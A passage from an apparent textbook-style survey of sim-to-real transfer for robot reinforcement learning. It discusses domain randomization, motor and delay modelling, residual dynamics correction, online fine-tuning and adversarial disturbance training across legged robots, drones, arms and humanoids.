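where V is the supplied voltage, R the resistance and K a constant from the data sheet. The real robot still often sank to its feet under controllers that worked in simulation, because a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. They added a curve for that too.

The second error was that the simulator left out delay. To measure it, the researchers sent a motor a brief pulse and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the joint controllers and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy. In the improved simulator, the policy received observations delayed by the measured amount.

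They randomized the simulation only after that, mostly within small margins around the measured values. Mass and motor strength varied by up to 20 per cent either way, inertia by up to 50 per cent, and delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. Random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons also hit the simulated robot every 1.2 seconds.

To separate the effects, they trained 100 controllers for each version of the method, ran the three with the highest simulated returns three times each on the robot, and measured how much performance dropped from simulation. Selecting controllers by simulated return exaggerates the drop because of the optimisation bias described earlier, but they did this for every version. The test gait was a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together.

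Controllers trained in the original simulator did badly on the robot, with or without random pushes in training. Controllers trained with pushes in the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation, but they failed if the simulator left out either the motor model or the delay. Randomization then narrowed the remaining gap. In the best version, all nine runs covered more than three metres and lasted the full time of about six seconds.

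So on this robot accuracy was necessary, and randomization helped once the motors were simulated accurately. But the test of the original simulator used only pushes, so it does not show whether randomizing the delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds would have been enough without measuring the delay.

Across a range of simulated test conditions, the returns of controllers trained with randomization varied less but were lower on average. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only when necessary.

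Controllers that received twelve sensor readings, including the motor angles, scored higher in simulation than those that received only four (the body's roll and pitch and how fast each was changing), but they did worse on the robot. Tan and colleagues suspect that with more inputs, the real robot more often produces combinations of readings that did not occur in training.

### ANYmal: learning the motors from data

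The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so the motors are fairly easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, a 32-kilogram robot built at ETH Zurich, has a gearbox and a spring between each motor and its joint. A command passes through a torque controller, a current controller and a voltage controller before it reaches the gears, and the robot cannot measure many of the states in between.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore kept ordinary physics for the body and replaced the motor equations with a small neural network, the actuator network. It computes the torque from the joint's speed and the difference between the joint's target and actual angles, both taken now and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds ago. This short history lets the network infer the motor's internal state.

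To collect training data, they had the robot move its feet up and down in sine waves of 5 to 10 centimetres, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while someone disturbed it by hand. All twelve joints have the same motor, so less than four minutes of recording at 400 readings per second gave more than a million examples. The network then learned to predict the measured torque. The average errors, in newton metres, were:

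| Motor model | Held-out recordings | Runs of trained walking policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal motor (exact torque, no delay) | 3.55 | 5.74 |
| Actuator network | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The network's error grew by about 30 per cent when trained policies controlled the robot, because the policies move the joints differently from the sine waves. The error was still about a sixth of the ideal motor's.

Hwangbo and colleagues also trained two policies in the same way without the actuator network, one with the ideal motor and one with a detailed set of equations that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy managed a single step on hardware. The legs shook violently, probably because the models did not capture the delays. The policy trained with the actuator network followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller.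 Another policy reached 1.5 metres per second on the robot (1.58 in simulation), a quarter faster than ANYmal's previous record.

All of these policies trained on 30 simulated robots with different masses, centres of mass and joint positions, because Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to 20 per cent in the design files. Randomizing the body did not compensate for a wrong motor model. However, the researchers did not randomize the motors or test the actuator network without the randomized bodies. The experiment therefore shows that this robot needed a better motor model than the equations provided, but not how much the randomization contributed.

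Over the next three months, the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff. Hwangbo and colleagues report that every policy still worked, though they give no figures. By contrast, OpenAI's 2018 policy lost most of its performance after changes to the hand. The stiffer spring may have been an easy change, since it should make a joint respond faster than the one the policies had trained with.

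### Laikago: walking without randomized dynamics

*Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) trained policies for the Laikago, another electric four-legged robot, and adapted them with a small number of trials on the real machine. The policies had failed when transferred without this adaptation. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) trained the same robot to trot and to pace (moving both legs on one side together) using a single set of physical parameters, and its policies worked on the robot without adaptation.

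They credit two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier one did not, and they set the gain k_p to 40 instead of 220. If a joint is 0.1 radians from its target, a gain of 40 produces a torque of 4 newton metres and a gain of 220 produces 22. At the lower gain, the leg rarely reaches its target, so the policy effectively controls how hard the leg pushes. At the higher gain, the policy controls where the leg goes, which causes trouble if the foot meets the ground earlier or later than expected.

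To test this, they reversed each choice in turn, with and without randomized mass, inertia, gain and delay. The table gives the largest disturbance that each kind of policy withstood in simulation, averaged over three policies, and whether it worked on the robot:

| Policy | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Works |
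| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Fails |
| Same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Fails |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Works |
| Trot, k_p = 160 | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Fails |
| Same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Fails |

With randomization, the policies tolerated more than twice as much delay but less added mass, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. Randomization did not fix either faulty design. Without the velocity estimate, the robot often fell sideways, and adding sideways pushes in training didn't help. With the original design, randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

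Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings". Their robot walks without randomized dynamics in training, which is enough to show that randomization is not always necessary. However, the policy's actions during training still included random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08, presumably in radians, so it did practise recovering from small errors.

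The second half also holds for the designs they tested, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier failure. They used a gain of 160 because 220 could make the robot unstable, and they did not rerun the earlier training method. A policy with memory might also have inferred the missing velocity from past joint angles.

The value of an extra sensor reading depends on whether the policy needs it and how well the simulator reproduces it. The Minitaur did better with fewer readings, which seems to contradict the findings above, but its policy had less need of extra ones. Its legs swing only forwards and backwards, so the policy had little control over sideways drift, and the designers supplied the rhythm of its trot.

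The dispute over randomization looks smaller when one compares each error with what an ordinary policy tolerates. On the Laikago, the real delay was less than 4 milliseconds, and the policies tolerated 16 or 17. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically accurate to within 5 per cent, and the policies could carry 8 to 10 extra kilograms on the real robot. There was therefore little to gain from randomizing either parameter. The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds would have been at the limit of what the Laikago policies tolerated. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, that limit rose to 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. They recommend finding the parameters to which a policy is sensitive and randomizing only those.

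This requires a simulator that predicts tolerance reasonably well, and theirs did so only in part. It was right about delay, but it predicted that the pacing robot could carry 20 kilograms and climb slopes of 11 to 13 degrees, while the real robot managed only 8 kilograms and 4 degrees.

Xie and colleagues tested one policy per gait on hardware and counted a test as passed if the robot stayed upright for 10 seconds, even if it did not match the commanded speed. They expect a larger sim-to-real gap for running and jumping. They accept that ANYmal needed its motor model and that policies which adapt to difficult ground need randomized surroundings in training.

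### A1: inferring the physics while walking

Measuring the motors does not help with a hidden patch of oil or a load that someone puts on the robot's back. These change the dynamics during use, and a robot whose policy does not adjust to them has to walk cautiously everywhere. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to infer such changes from the robot's own movements, a method they call rapid motor adaptation. They used the A1, a relatively cheap 12-kilogram robot made by Unitree.

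Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the policy learns to walk with access to 17 numbers, including the payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A network compresses these into eight numbers, z, which the policy receives along with its sensor readings. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last half second of movements and commands. It can do this because the difference between the commanded and the actual movement depends on the hidden physical conditions. The module trains on walks in which the policy uses the module's own estimates, so the training data also include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.

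On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module updates z 10 times a second. Kumar and colleagues relied on wide parameter ranges, such as friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and payloads up to 6 kilograms, rather than calibrating the simulator to the robot.

They compared the method with several alternatives in simulation, with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training:

| Method | Success in simulation |
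|---|---|
| Policy given the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization, no adaptation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical numbers | 56.5% |
| Same policy, adaptation module removed | 52.1% |
| Optimising z with trial runs | 41.7% |

Estimating z worked better than estimating the physical quantities, perhaps because different combinations of those quantities can have the same effect on the robot. The policy only needs an estimate of that effect to walk well. The test also favored methods that adapt quickly, since the physics changed about once a second on average. The method in the last row needs many steps of experience in each new situation.

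On the real robot, the success rates varied with the ground:

| Terrain | Success |
|---|---|
| Sand, mud, dirt, tall vegetation | 100% |
| Foam mattress, uneven foam | 100% |
| Oily plastic sheet, with plastic-wrapped feet | 90% |
| Step down of 15 cm | 80% |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% |
| Down the stairs of a hiking trail | 70% |

The simulator contained only rigid, uneven ground, so training did not include most of these surfaces. The robot could also carry 12 kilograms, twice the largest payload in training. These results are impressive for a robot without a camera, but the samples are small. Each indoor figure comes from five trials, and five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

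In one real run across the oily sheet, the module responded when the feet began to slip. Two components of z shifted, the gait recovered its rhythm, and the components stayed at their new values while the ground remained slippery. OpenAI had no such record of its robot hand adapting during a real trial.

The hardware tests are less informative about whether adaptation beats robustness. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared their method only with the manufacturer's controller and with their own policy without the module. The manufacturer's controller failed on uneven foam. The policy without the module mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. Removing the module put that policy at a disadvantage, because it had learned to rely on a correct z. In simulation it did 10 percentage points worse than the policy from ordinary domain randomization. The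 domain-randomization policy never ran on the robot, so adaptation's 11-point advantage over it was measured only in simulation.

### Why walking tolerates some errors and not others

All four robots coped with wrong masses or unfamiliar ground, but a wrong model of delay or torque stopped two of them from walking. One reason for the tolerance is that a walking robot can correct itself at every step. If an error in the simulator pushes the robot 1 centimetre off balance at each step, and feedback halves the existing deviation each time, the deviation never exceeds 2 centimetres. If the existing deviation instead grew by 10 per cent per step, with the same 1 centimetre added each time, it would reach 57 centimetres after 20 steps. Feedback can keep a constant error in the kernel harmless as long as the robot corrects deviations faster than they grow.

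Being able to get up after a fall limits the damage when this fails. In the simulation lemma's worst case, a robot that cannot get up loses about half its return. If the same robot can get up in ten steps and carry on, it loses only about 9 per cent. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate policy for getting up, and it succeeded from all nine starting positions they tried, including one almost upside down.

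Delay is different because it undermines the feedback itself. Suppose a joint's controller works with readings that are d seconds old and tries to hold the joint at angle 0. Over a short delay, the old angle is approximately q − d q̇, so the torque is approximately

−k_p q − (k_d − k_p d) q̇,

apart from a small term in the acceleration. The delay reduces the damping by k_p d. Once k_p d exceeds k_d, the controller adds energy to every swing and the joint starts to shake. With the gains Hwangbo and colleagues used, 50 and 0.1, this happens at a delay of 2 milliseconds. Friction in the real joint raises the limit, but the calculation shows how a few milliseconds can matter. A wrong mass, by contrast, changes how fast the joint swings back, and the damping still brings it to rest.

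Torque limits are also hard to tolerate, because feedback corrects an error by pushing harder, which is impossible when the motor is already at its maximum. If a landing requires 30 newton metres at the knee and the motor can deliver only 25, the leg gives way whatever the policy commands. The limit can also change during a run, since torque depends on battery voltage. A slow walk may never come near the limit, but ANYmal's fast gait used the full 40 newton metres and the maximum joint speed, so it depended on the simulator having those limits right.

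Randomization can teach a policy to stay away from hardware limits that are uncertain, but the robot then moves more slowly. Engineers can use the hardware's full range only if they know where its limits are.

### Identification and randomization in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats randomization as a trade-off. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, warns that randomization may make a policy slower or less precise, and instead uses hardware data to find better simulator parameters. The usual method is to replay a real run in the simulator, but the simulator must then start in exactly the robot's state, which is not always possible. The paper therefore compares the distributions of simulated and real data.

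Others combine the two. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) first trains a policy with the simulator's built-in motors, which are fast to compute but unrealistic. It then continues training with an explicit model of delayed motors and extensive randomization. The ranges in two other papers from 2026, *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* and *KiRAS*, are close to those for the Minitaur or narrower:

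| Parameter | Minitaur, 2018 | A1, 2021 | *A Trainable CPG Framework* | *KiRAS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.4 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Mass | ±20% | 0 to +6 kg | −1 to +2 kg | −0.5 to +0.25 kg |
| Motor strength | ±20% | ±10% | ±10% | – |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | – | – | 0 to 15 ms |

Such ranges cover measurement error and ordinary floors, but not a robot that has changed a great deal since the engineers built the simulator. For that case, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) measures the whole robot instead of its motors. Several policies trained in simulation first collect a limited batch of real walking data. The paper uses these data and simulated data to train a model of the robot's complete dynamics, then continues training the policy inside that model. It demonstrates this on a real legged robot under changes well outside the randomized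 range. The new model is also a nominal environment with errors, which are likely to be largest in states that the real data do not cover.

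## Drones, arms and humanoids: correcting the simulator with real data

Measuring ANYmal's motors corrected one part of its simulator. Engineers can also move P0 closer to P* by fitting a residual model to recordings of the whole robot moving. This is most useful when a task needs the robot's full speed and strength. However, the model describes only that robot, in the condition it was in when the recordings were made.

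### A racing drone and 50 seconds of flight

A cautious policy does not win drone races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous system that flies an 870-gram quadcopter whose propellers can lift about four times its weight. A race is three laps of a 75-metre course through seven square gates. Swift uses only its onboard camera and motion sensors, and its human opponents flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion.

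The simulator was already detailed. Its model of the air forces came from real flights on the same track, it tracked the battery's voltage, and it predicted individual motor commands to within 1 per cent. Two errors remained. The simulated drone accelerated slightly differently from the real one, and the real drone's position estimate was inexact. At racing speed, the camera images blur and the estimate drifts.

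To measure both errors, Kaufmann's team flew a simulation-trained policy on the real course for about 50 seconds. Motion-capture cameras supplied the true position, which the policy used to fly, while the team recorded the estimates from the onboard sensors. They then fitted two residual models:

- The perception model describes the error in the estimated position, velocity and orientation. These errors vary from flight to flight, so the team used Gaussian processes, which give a distribution over possible errors. Training draws an entire drift curve from this distribution instead of fresh noise at every step, because a drifting estimate stays wrong for a while.
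- The dynamics model describes the error in the simulated acceleration, which was largely repeatable. It stores 800 to 1,000 recorded samples. At each simulated step it finds the five closest to the current state and thrust, and corrects the acceleration by their average error.

The policy trained for 100 million steps in the original simulator, then for another 20 million in the corrected one. The team did not randomize the drone's dynamics at either stage.

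Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, all national or international champions who had practised on the course for a week. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true win rate, based on 15 wins in 25 races, runs from 39 to 79 per cent, so the races show that Swift was competitive with the champions but not that it was better. Part of its speed is unrelated to the simulator, because Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220.

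The races do not show how much the residual models contributed, because no policy trained without them raced. Kaufmann and colleagues made that comparison in simulation, testing Swift's approach against a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with randomized dynamics and observations, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the course under ideal conditions. With either realistic air forces or realistic sensing errors, none of the three alternatives completed a lap, while Swift's approach succeeded every time.

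This test favours the corrected policy, because the realistic sensing errors came from the same perception model that Swift had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods with and without real data is not entirely fair, and in a further test they gave the alternatives the perception model too. All of them improved, but only Swift reliably finished the course. This is good evidence that knowing the actual errors helps, but weaker evidence against randomization, since nobody flew the randomized policy on the real drone.

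Both residual models become unreliable away from the recorded flights. The dynamics model always returns the average of the five closest samples, even if the closest one comes from a completely different manoeuvre. A Gaussian process's predictions become less certain farther from its data, but this doesn't replace the missing measurements. The circular course limits the problem because the drone passes the same gates on every lap. To check, the team recorded new flights with the corrected policy and repeated the procedure. In simulation, this changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by about 9 centimetres, so one round of correction was nearly enough for this track.

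Changes that come after training are harder to cover. Swift relies on the surroundings looking as they did during training, and a change in the lighting can make it fail. It also wasn't trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flew.

### A humanoid with corrected actions

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) changes the action that enters the simulator, whereas Swift's dynamics model adds a correction to the simulated acceleration. The robot in *ASAP* is the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall with 23 controlled joints. It has to copy athletic movements, such as jumps and kicks, from videos of people.

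A policy first learns each movement in simulation, with basic domain randomization. The robot then performs the movements while sensors and motion-capture cameras record its states and actions. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator produces a different motion, and this difference is the training signal. A second network, the delta action model, receives the state s and action a and outputs a correction Δa, so that the simulator computes

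s′ = f(s, a + Δa),

where f is the simulator's ordinary physics. Reinforcement learning trains the network to make s′ match the recorded next state, with a penalty for large corrections. Its weights then stay fixed while the movement policy trains further in the corrected simulator. The robot finally runs the new policy without the delta action model.

The delta action model is removed at the end because the real robot already has the error that the model reproduces in simulation. Suppose a real joint moves only 80 per cent as far as commanded. The delta action model learns to subtract 20 per cent from every command, so the simulated joint falls short too, and the policy learns to command 12.5 degrees when it needs 10. On the real robot, that command moves the joint 10 degrees. If the model were still in place, it would cut the command to 10 degrees, and the joint would move only 8.

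Another option is to skip the extra training and cancel the correction directly, by choosing at each step the action whose corrected version equals the old policy's action. Gao and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, and both tracked the movements worse than the uncorrected policy. Cancelling the error one step at a time ignores later consequences and can lead to actions that the recordings do not cover.

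To compare types of correction, they trained in one simulator, IsaacGym, and used two others, IsaacSim and Genesis, in place of reality. System identification searched for better values of the body's mass, its centre of mass and the gains of the joint controllers. Another method trained a network to correct the simulator's predicted next state directly. The table gives the average position error of the robot's body parts, in millimetres, when IsaacGym replayed motions from IsaacSim:

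| Simulator | 0.25 s replay | 0.5 s replay | 1 s replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Identified parameters | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Corrected next state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
| Corrected action | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

The action correction made no difference over a quarter of a second but halved the error over a full second. Identification hardly helped, probably because the simulators differ in ways that those parameters cannot express. Correcting the next state directly can represent any error, but it overfitted the recordings, and its mistakes fed into later predictions. An action correction can only produce motions that some action would cause in the simulator, so it has less room to overfit but cannot reproduce every real effect. For example, if a real foot slides on a wet floor, there may be no joint command that makes the simulated foot slide the same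 way on a dry floor.

Accurate replay is not quite the same as a good policy, however. Training the delta action model on stretches of 1.5 seconds gave the most accurate replays, but stretches of one second led to the best final policy. The errors of the retrained policies, again in millimetres, were:

| Correction | Easy movements, Genesis | Hard movements, IsaacSim | Hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
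| None | 140 | 148 | 175 |
| Identified parameters | 127 | 165 | 186 |
| Corrected next state | 168 | 137 | 190 |
| Corrected action | 125 | 129 | 129 |
| No mismatch (tested in IsaacGym) | 97.5 | 116 | 116 |

Identification did almost as well as the action correction on easy movements, but worse than no correction on hard ones. The uncorrected policy had already trained with basic domain randomization, so the improvement is in addition to any gain from that randomization. The table does not include a policy trained with wider randomization ranges.

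Collecting data from the real robot was much harder. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded motion clips, but the fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is difficult to model, and used 100 clips. The average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a basketball player's celebration that was not in the recordings.

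The second result is encouraging because the ankle correction carried over to a movement outside its data. But only two movements were tested, and the hardware tests compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one, so the evidence for an advantage over identification comes from the tests between simulators. The delta action model also has no input for motor temperature. If a hot motor is weaker than a cold one, the model still applies the same correction to both whenever the body's position, speed and command are the same, so it can at best learn an average over the recording sessions.

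### Continuing to train on the robot

The most direct way to get data from the states a new policy visits is to keep training on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on hardware. An arm had to find a cube by camera and lift it, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park as quickly as possible. All three robots started with policies trained in simulation.

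The training used a standard algorithm with two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Simply continuing this training on the robot can destroy the policy's existing skill. The critic learned its ratings under P0, so some of them are too high under P*. The actor then learns to choose the overrated actions, which take the robot to states where the critic is even less accurate.

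As and colleagues analyse this spiral with a simple bound. Let E be the critic's error after the switch to real data, and suppose each critic update leaves a fraction q of the error, with q below 1. After M critic updates, the actor's next update differs from the one it would make with an accurate critic by at most

β c qᴹ E,

where β is the actor's learning rate and c measures how strongly critic errors affect the actor. With q = 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90 per cent of the error, while 20 updates leave about 12 per cent. The remedy is therefore to update the actor less often and in smaller steps. The bound is only a local approximation, and it assumes that the critic's updates do reduce its error, which is not guaranteed with large neural networks.

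On hardware, the remedy worked. Updating the actor once for every 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate, led to steady improvement on all three robots. With equally frequent updates and a shared learning rate, none of them improved. Three further choices affected the result:

- *A warm start.* The robot first collects data with its simulation-trained policy unchanged. The race car needed only 1,250 steps for this, or about 21 seconds of driving. Without a warm start, performance dropped on the race car and the Go1, but the arm learned well anyway.
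- *Old data.* Reusing data from earlier real training runs made learning faster on all three robots. Half of each training batch came from the old data at first, and this share gradually fell to zero.
- *Many randomized simulators.* Go1 policies trained in 128 and in 8,192 randomized copies of the simulator scored about the same in simulation, but the first was less stable on the robot and earned much less reward.

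The last result means real training did not replace domain randomization, because the robot needs a policy good enough to collect useful data without constantly falling. With such a policy, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets. The Go1 experiment is less informative about model mismatch because the team deliberately restricted the speed commands during simulated training to leave the robot something to learn.

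Continued training can adapt the policy to changes in the robot, but once training stops, the policy remains fitted to the conditions of its last data. Continued training also needs a reward that the real system can measure, and in these experiments a person had to reset the robot and keep it safe.

The old data can come from a simulator too. As and colleagues recommend keeping simulated data in the mix at first, to stabilise the critic, and then removing it because it reflects the wrong dynamics. Engineers use a similar mixture, called co-training, for policies that learn by copying demonstrations. The policy minimises

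α × (average error on real demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (average error on simulated demonstrations).

If 50 real demonstrations are pooled with 5,000 simulated ones, only 1 per cent of the pool is real. Setting α to 0.5 gives each real demonstration 100 times the weight of a simulated one. The simulated demonstrations can show many more object positions than people have time to record, while the real ones show what the robot's cameras see and how objects actually respond. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that data from another source must also be mapped to the robot's own actions. Co-training does not correct the simulator. If real and simulated demonstrations call for different actions in situations that look the same, the policy may learn a compromise that suits neither.

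### Using a wrong simulator to explore

Continued training relies on the simulation-trained policy sometimes coming close enough to success to learn from the attempt. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker et al., 2024) considers the case where the best policy in simulation fails in the real world, and proposes using the simulator to learn how to explore instead.

An example shows why this can work. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, to bring a peg to a hole. It then has to choose one of ten ways to push. In the simulator the third push works, but in reality only the seventh does. The simulator's best policy always tries the third push, so it always fails on the real robot. A robot that explores at random from the start reaches the hole about once in a million attempts and then picks the right push one time in ten, so it needs about ten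 million attempts on average.

The simulator is useless for choosing the final push but very useful for reaching the hole. Suppose the robot follows the simulator's route there and then chooses the push at random. If the simulated and real kernels differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.01 at each of the 20 steps on the way, the robot reaches the real hole with probability at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. It then picks the right push one time in ten, so it needs at most about 12 attempts on average to succeed.

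The condition on the model error follows from the same calculation. If an exploring policy reaches a useful state within H steps with probability p in the simulator, and the error per step is at most e, it reaches that state in reality with probability at least

p − [1 − (1 − e)ᴴ].

With p = 1, H = 20 and e = 0.2, this is only about 0.012, and the robot may need almost 900 attempts. Exploration can therefore work when the simulator is wrong about what to do at the end, but not when it is badly wrong about how to get there. Exploration also cannot lead the robot to a useful state that the simulator does not contain, and each failed attempt happens on real hardware.

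### Sending positions instead of actions

All these methods change the simulator or the policy. Another option is to make the real robot behave more like the simulated one. *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot arm that threads a cable through a row of U-shaped clips. The policy outputs changes in joint position, and the resulting motion depends on the joint controllers, which differ between the simulator and the real arm.

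Their system therefore runs a simulator during the real task. At every step it

1. reads the real arm's joint angles and sets the simulated arm to the same angles,
2. gives the policy these angles and the cable's position, which it estimates from camera images,
3. carries out the policy's action in the simulator, and
4. sends the resulting joint angles to the real arm as its next target.

As long as the real controller reaches each target, the arm ends up where the simulator predicted, even if the real and simulated controllers work quite differently. This removes the kernel mismatch for the arm's own joints without anyone having to measure it. The simulated arm also cannot pass through the table or the clips, so the real arm does not receive a target inside them.

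Tao and colleagues compared this with the usual approach of tuning the simulated controller to match the real one. After careful tuning, simulated and real joint angles still differed by half a degree on average. With an arm stretched out 80 centimetres, half a degree at the shoulder moves the hand by 7 millimetres, which matters when threading a cable. From 20 starting positions with one clip, the system with the simulator running succeeded 15 times. The tuned controller succeeded 10 times when training included a penalty for touching the table or clip, and never without it. With so few trials, chance would produce a difference like that between 15 and 10 about one time in five. Changing the simulated controller's gains hardly affected the new method, which succeeded 14 times out of 20 with either lower or higher gains.

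With one, two and three clips, the arm succeeded in 24, 22 and 18 of 24 trials. An earlier system, trained on more than a thousand human demonstrations, succeeded in 19, 14 and 12. But those figures come from the earlier paper, and the new system had the advantage of exact clip positions.

The method does not correct errors in the simulated cable, which is a chain of rigid links with springy joints. The policy copes with these errors by watching the real cable and by having trained from many starting positions. When training always started with the cable in the same place, the arm succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, compared with 15 when the start varied by up to 40 centimetres. The arm has to stop and wait for the simulator at every step, so the method suits slow tasks and would not work for a racing drone or a jumping humanoid.

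### A care robot that had to slow down

A robot that lifts people has a similar controller problem, and the forces are much larger. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid called AIREC to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator used the simple joint controller described for the four-legged robots, but the real robot has a more complicated one whose exact equations the team did not know. The simulated and real motions differed more when the joints moved faster.

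The team slowed the robot's motions instead of correcting the simulator for this. They recorded successful motions in simulation, where the policy runs 30 times a second, and replayed them on the robot at 10 steps a second. At a third of the speed, a joint that follows its command with a fixed delay lags a third as far behind, and the forces needed to accelerate the arms fall to a ninth. The force needed to hold up the patient stays the same, so slowing down cannot make up for a motor that is too weak.

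Another error was that the simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor. The policy had learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped over a real one. The team enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator so that the policy would keep the robot farther away. They also measured the bed, the wheelchair and a medical mannequin, and matched the simulated scene to those measurements.

With these changes, AIREC lifted the 15-kilogram mannequin from the bed and placed it in the wheelchair without human help. Miller and colleagues present this as showing that the motion is physically possible, and give no success rate. The same replay sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the safety system often stopped the robot as it lowered the mannequin because joints neared their limits.

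In simulation, the policy learned to hold the person more tightly when random forces pushed on the body, and it could adapt to people of different weights. Little of this ability carried over to the real robot, because a replay sends the same joint positions whatever happens. If the mannequin slips, the arms do not adjust.

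## Adversarial and worst-case training put to the test

The care robot's policy learned to hold a person more tightly because random forces pushed on the body in simulation. But random forces can easily miss the most harmful pattern. Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed in the same direction for ten consecutive steps, and the simulator picks one of eight directions at random at every step. The chance that all the pushes in a given ten-step stretch share a direction is one in 134 million. An adversary that learns from the robot's falls could find this pattern much sooner. So could a designer who thought of keeping the direction fixed for a whole episode, so an adversary is most useful when nobody knows in advance what to vary.

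### A game between two policies

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an opponent. Their inspiration was H-infinity control, a form of robust control that limits how strongly disturbances can affect a system. They start from the observation that an error in the model acts like an extra force. If a robot's body is heavier than the simulator assumes by Δm, the simulated body would move like the real one if an extra force of

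Δm (g − v̇)

acted on it, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and v̇ the body's own acceleration, both as vectors. For one extra kilogram and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this force is about 11 newtons.

Their method has two policies. The protagonist controls the robot, and the adversary pushes on points that the designer has chosen, such as both feet of a two-legged walker. At every step both see the state and act at the same time. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. Training alternates between them:

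1. Keep the adversary fixed, run the simulator, and update the protagonist several times.
2. Keep the protagonist fixed and update the adversary in the same way.
3. Repeat until neither changes much.

The designer also limits the adversary's force. A limit of zero reduces the method to ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very high limit makes the protagonist fail whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

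This game is a robust MDP with an unusual uncertainty set. Write ν(b|s) for the probability that the adversary applies force b in state s. For any fixed ν, the protagonist faces an ordinary decision problem with the kernel

P_ν(s′|s,a) = Σ ν(b|s) P0(s′|s,a,b).

The uncertainty set contains the kernels P_ν for all ν, and the force limit sets its radius. The adversary can choose its force separately in each state but doesn't see the protagonist's current action, so the set is s-rectangular, not (s,a)-rectangular.

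Unlike a total variation set, a set of pushes gives the protagonist a reason to avoid ledges, because a push does more damage there than on open ground. But the set omits any error that a push at the chosen points cannot imitate. For example, a force on the torso cannot reproduce torque that arrives late at all of a robot's joints, and an unmodelled delay was one of the two errors that stopped the Minitaur from walking.

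The alternating updates are also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) restates that the game has at least one equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions. For example, a robot might be able to brace against pushes from the left or from the right. At the equilibrium, the robot and the adversary both choose a side at random. With alternating updates, however, the robot learns to brace left against an adversary that pushes from the left, the adversary switches to the right, the robot follows, and this cycle can repeat forever.

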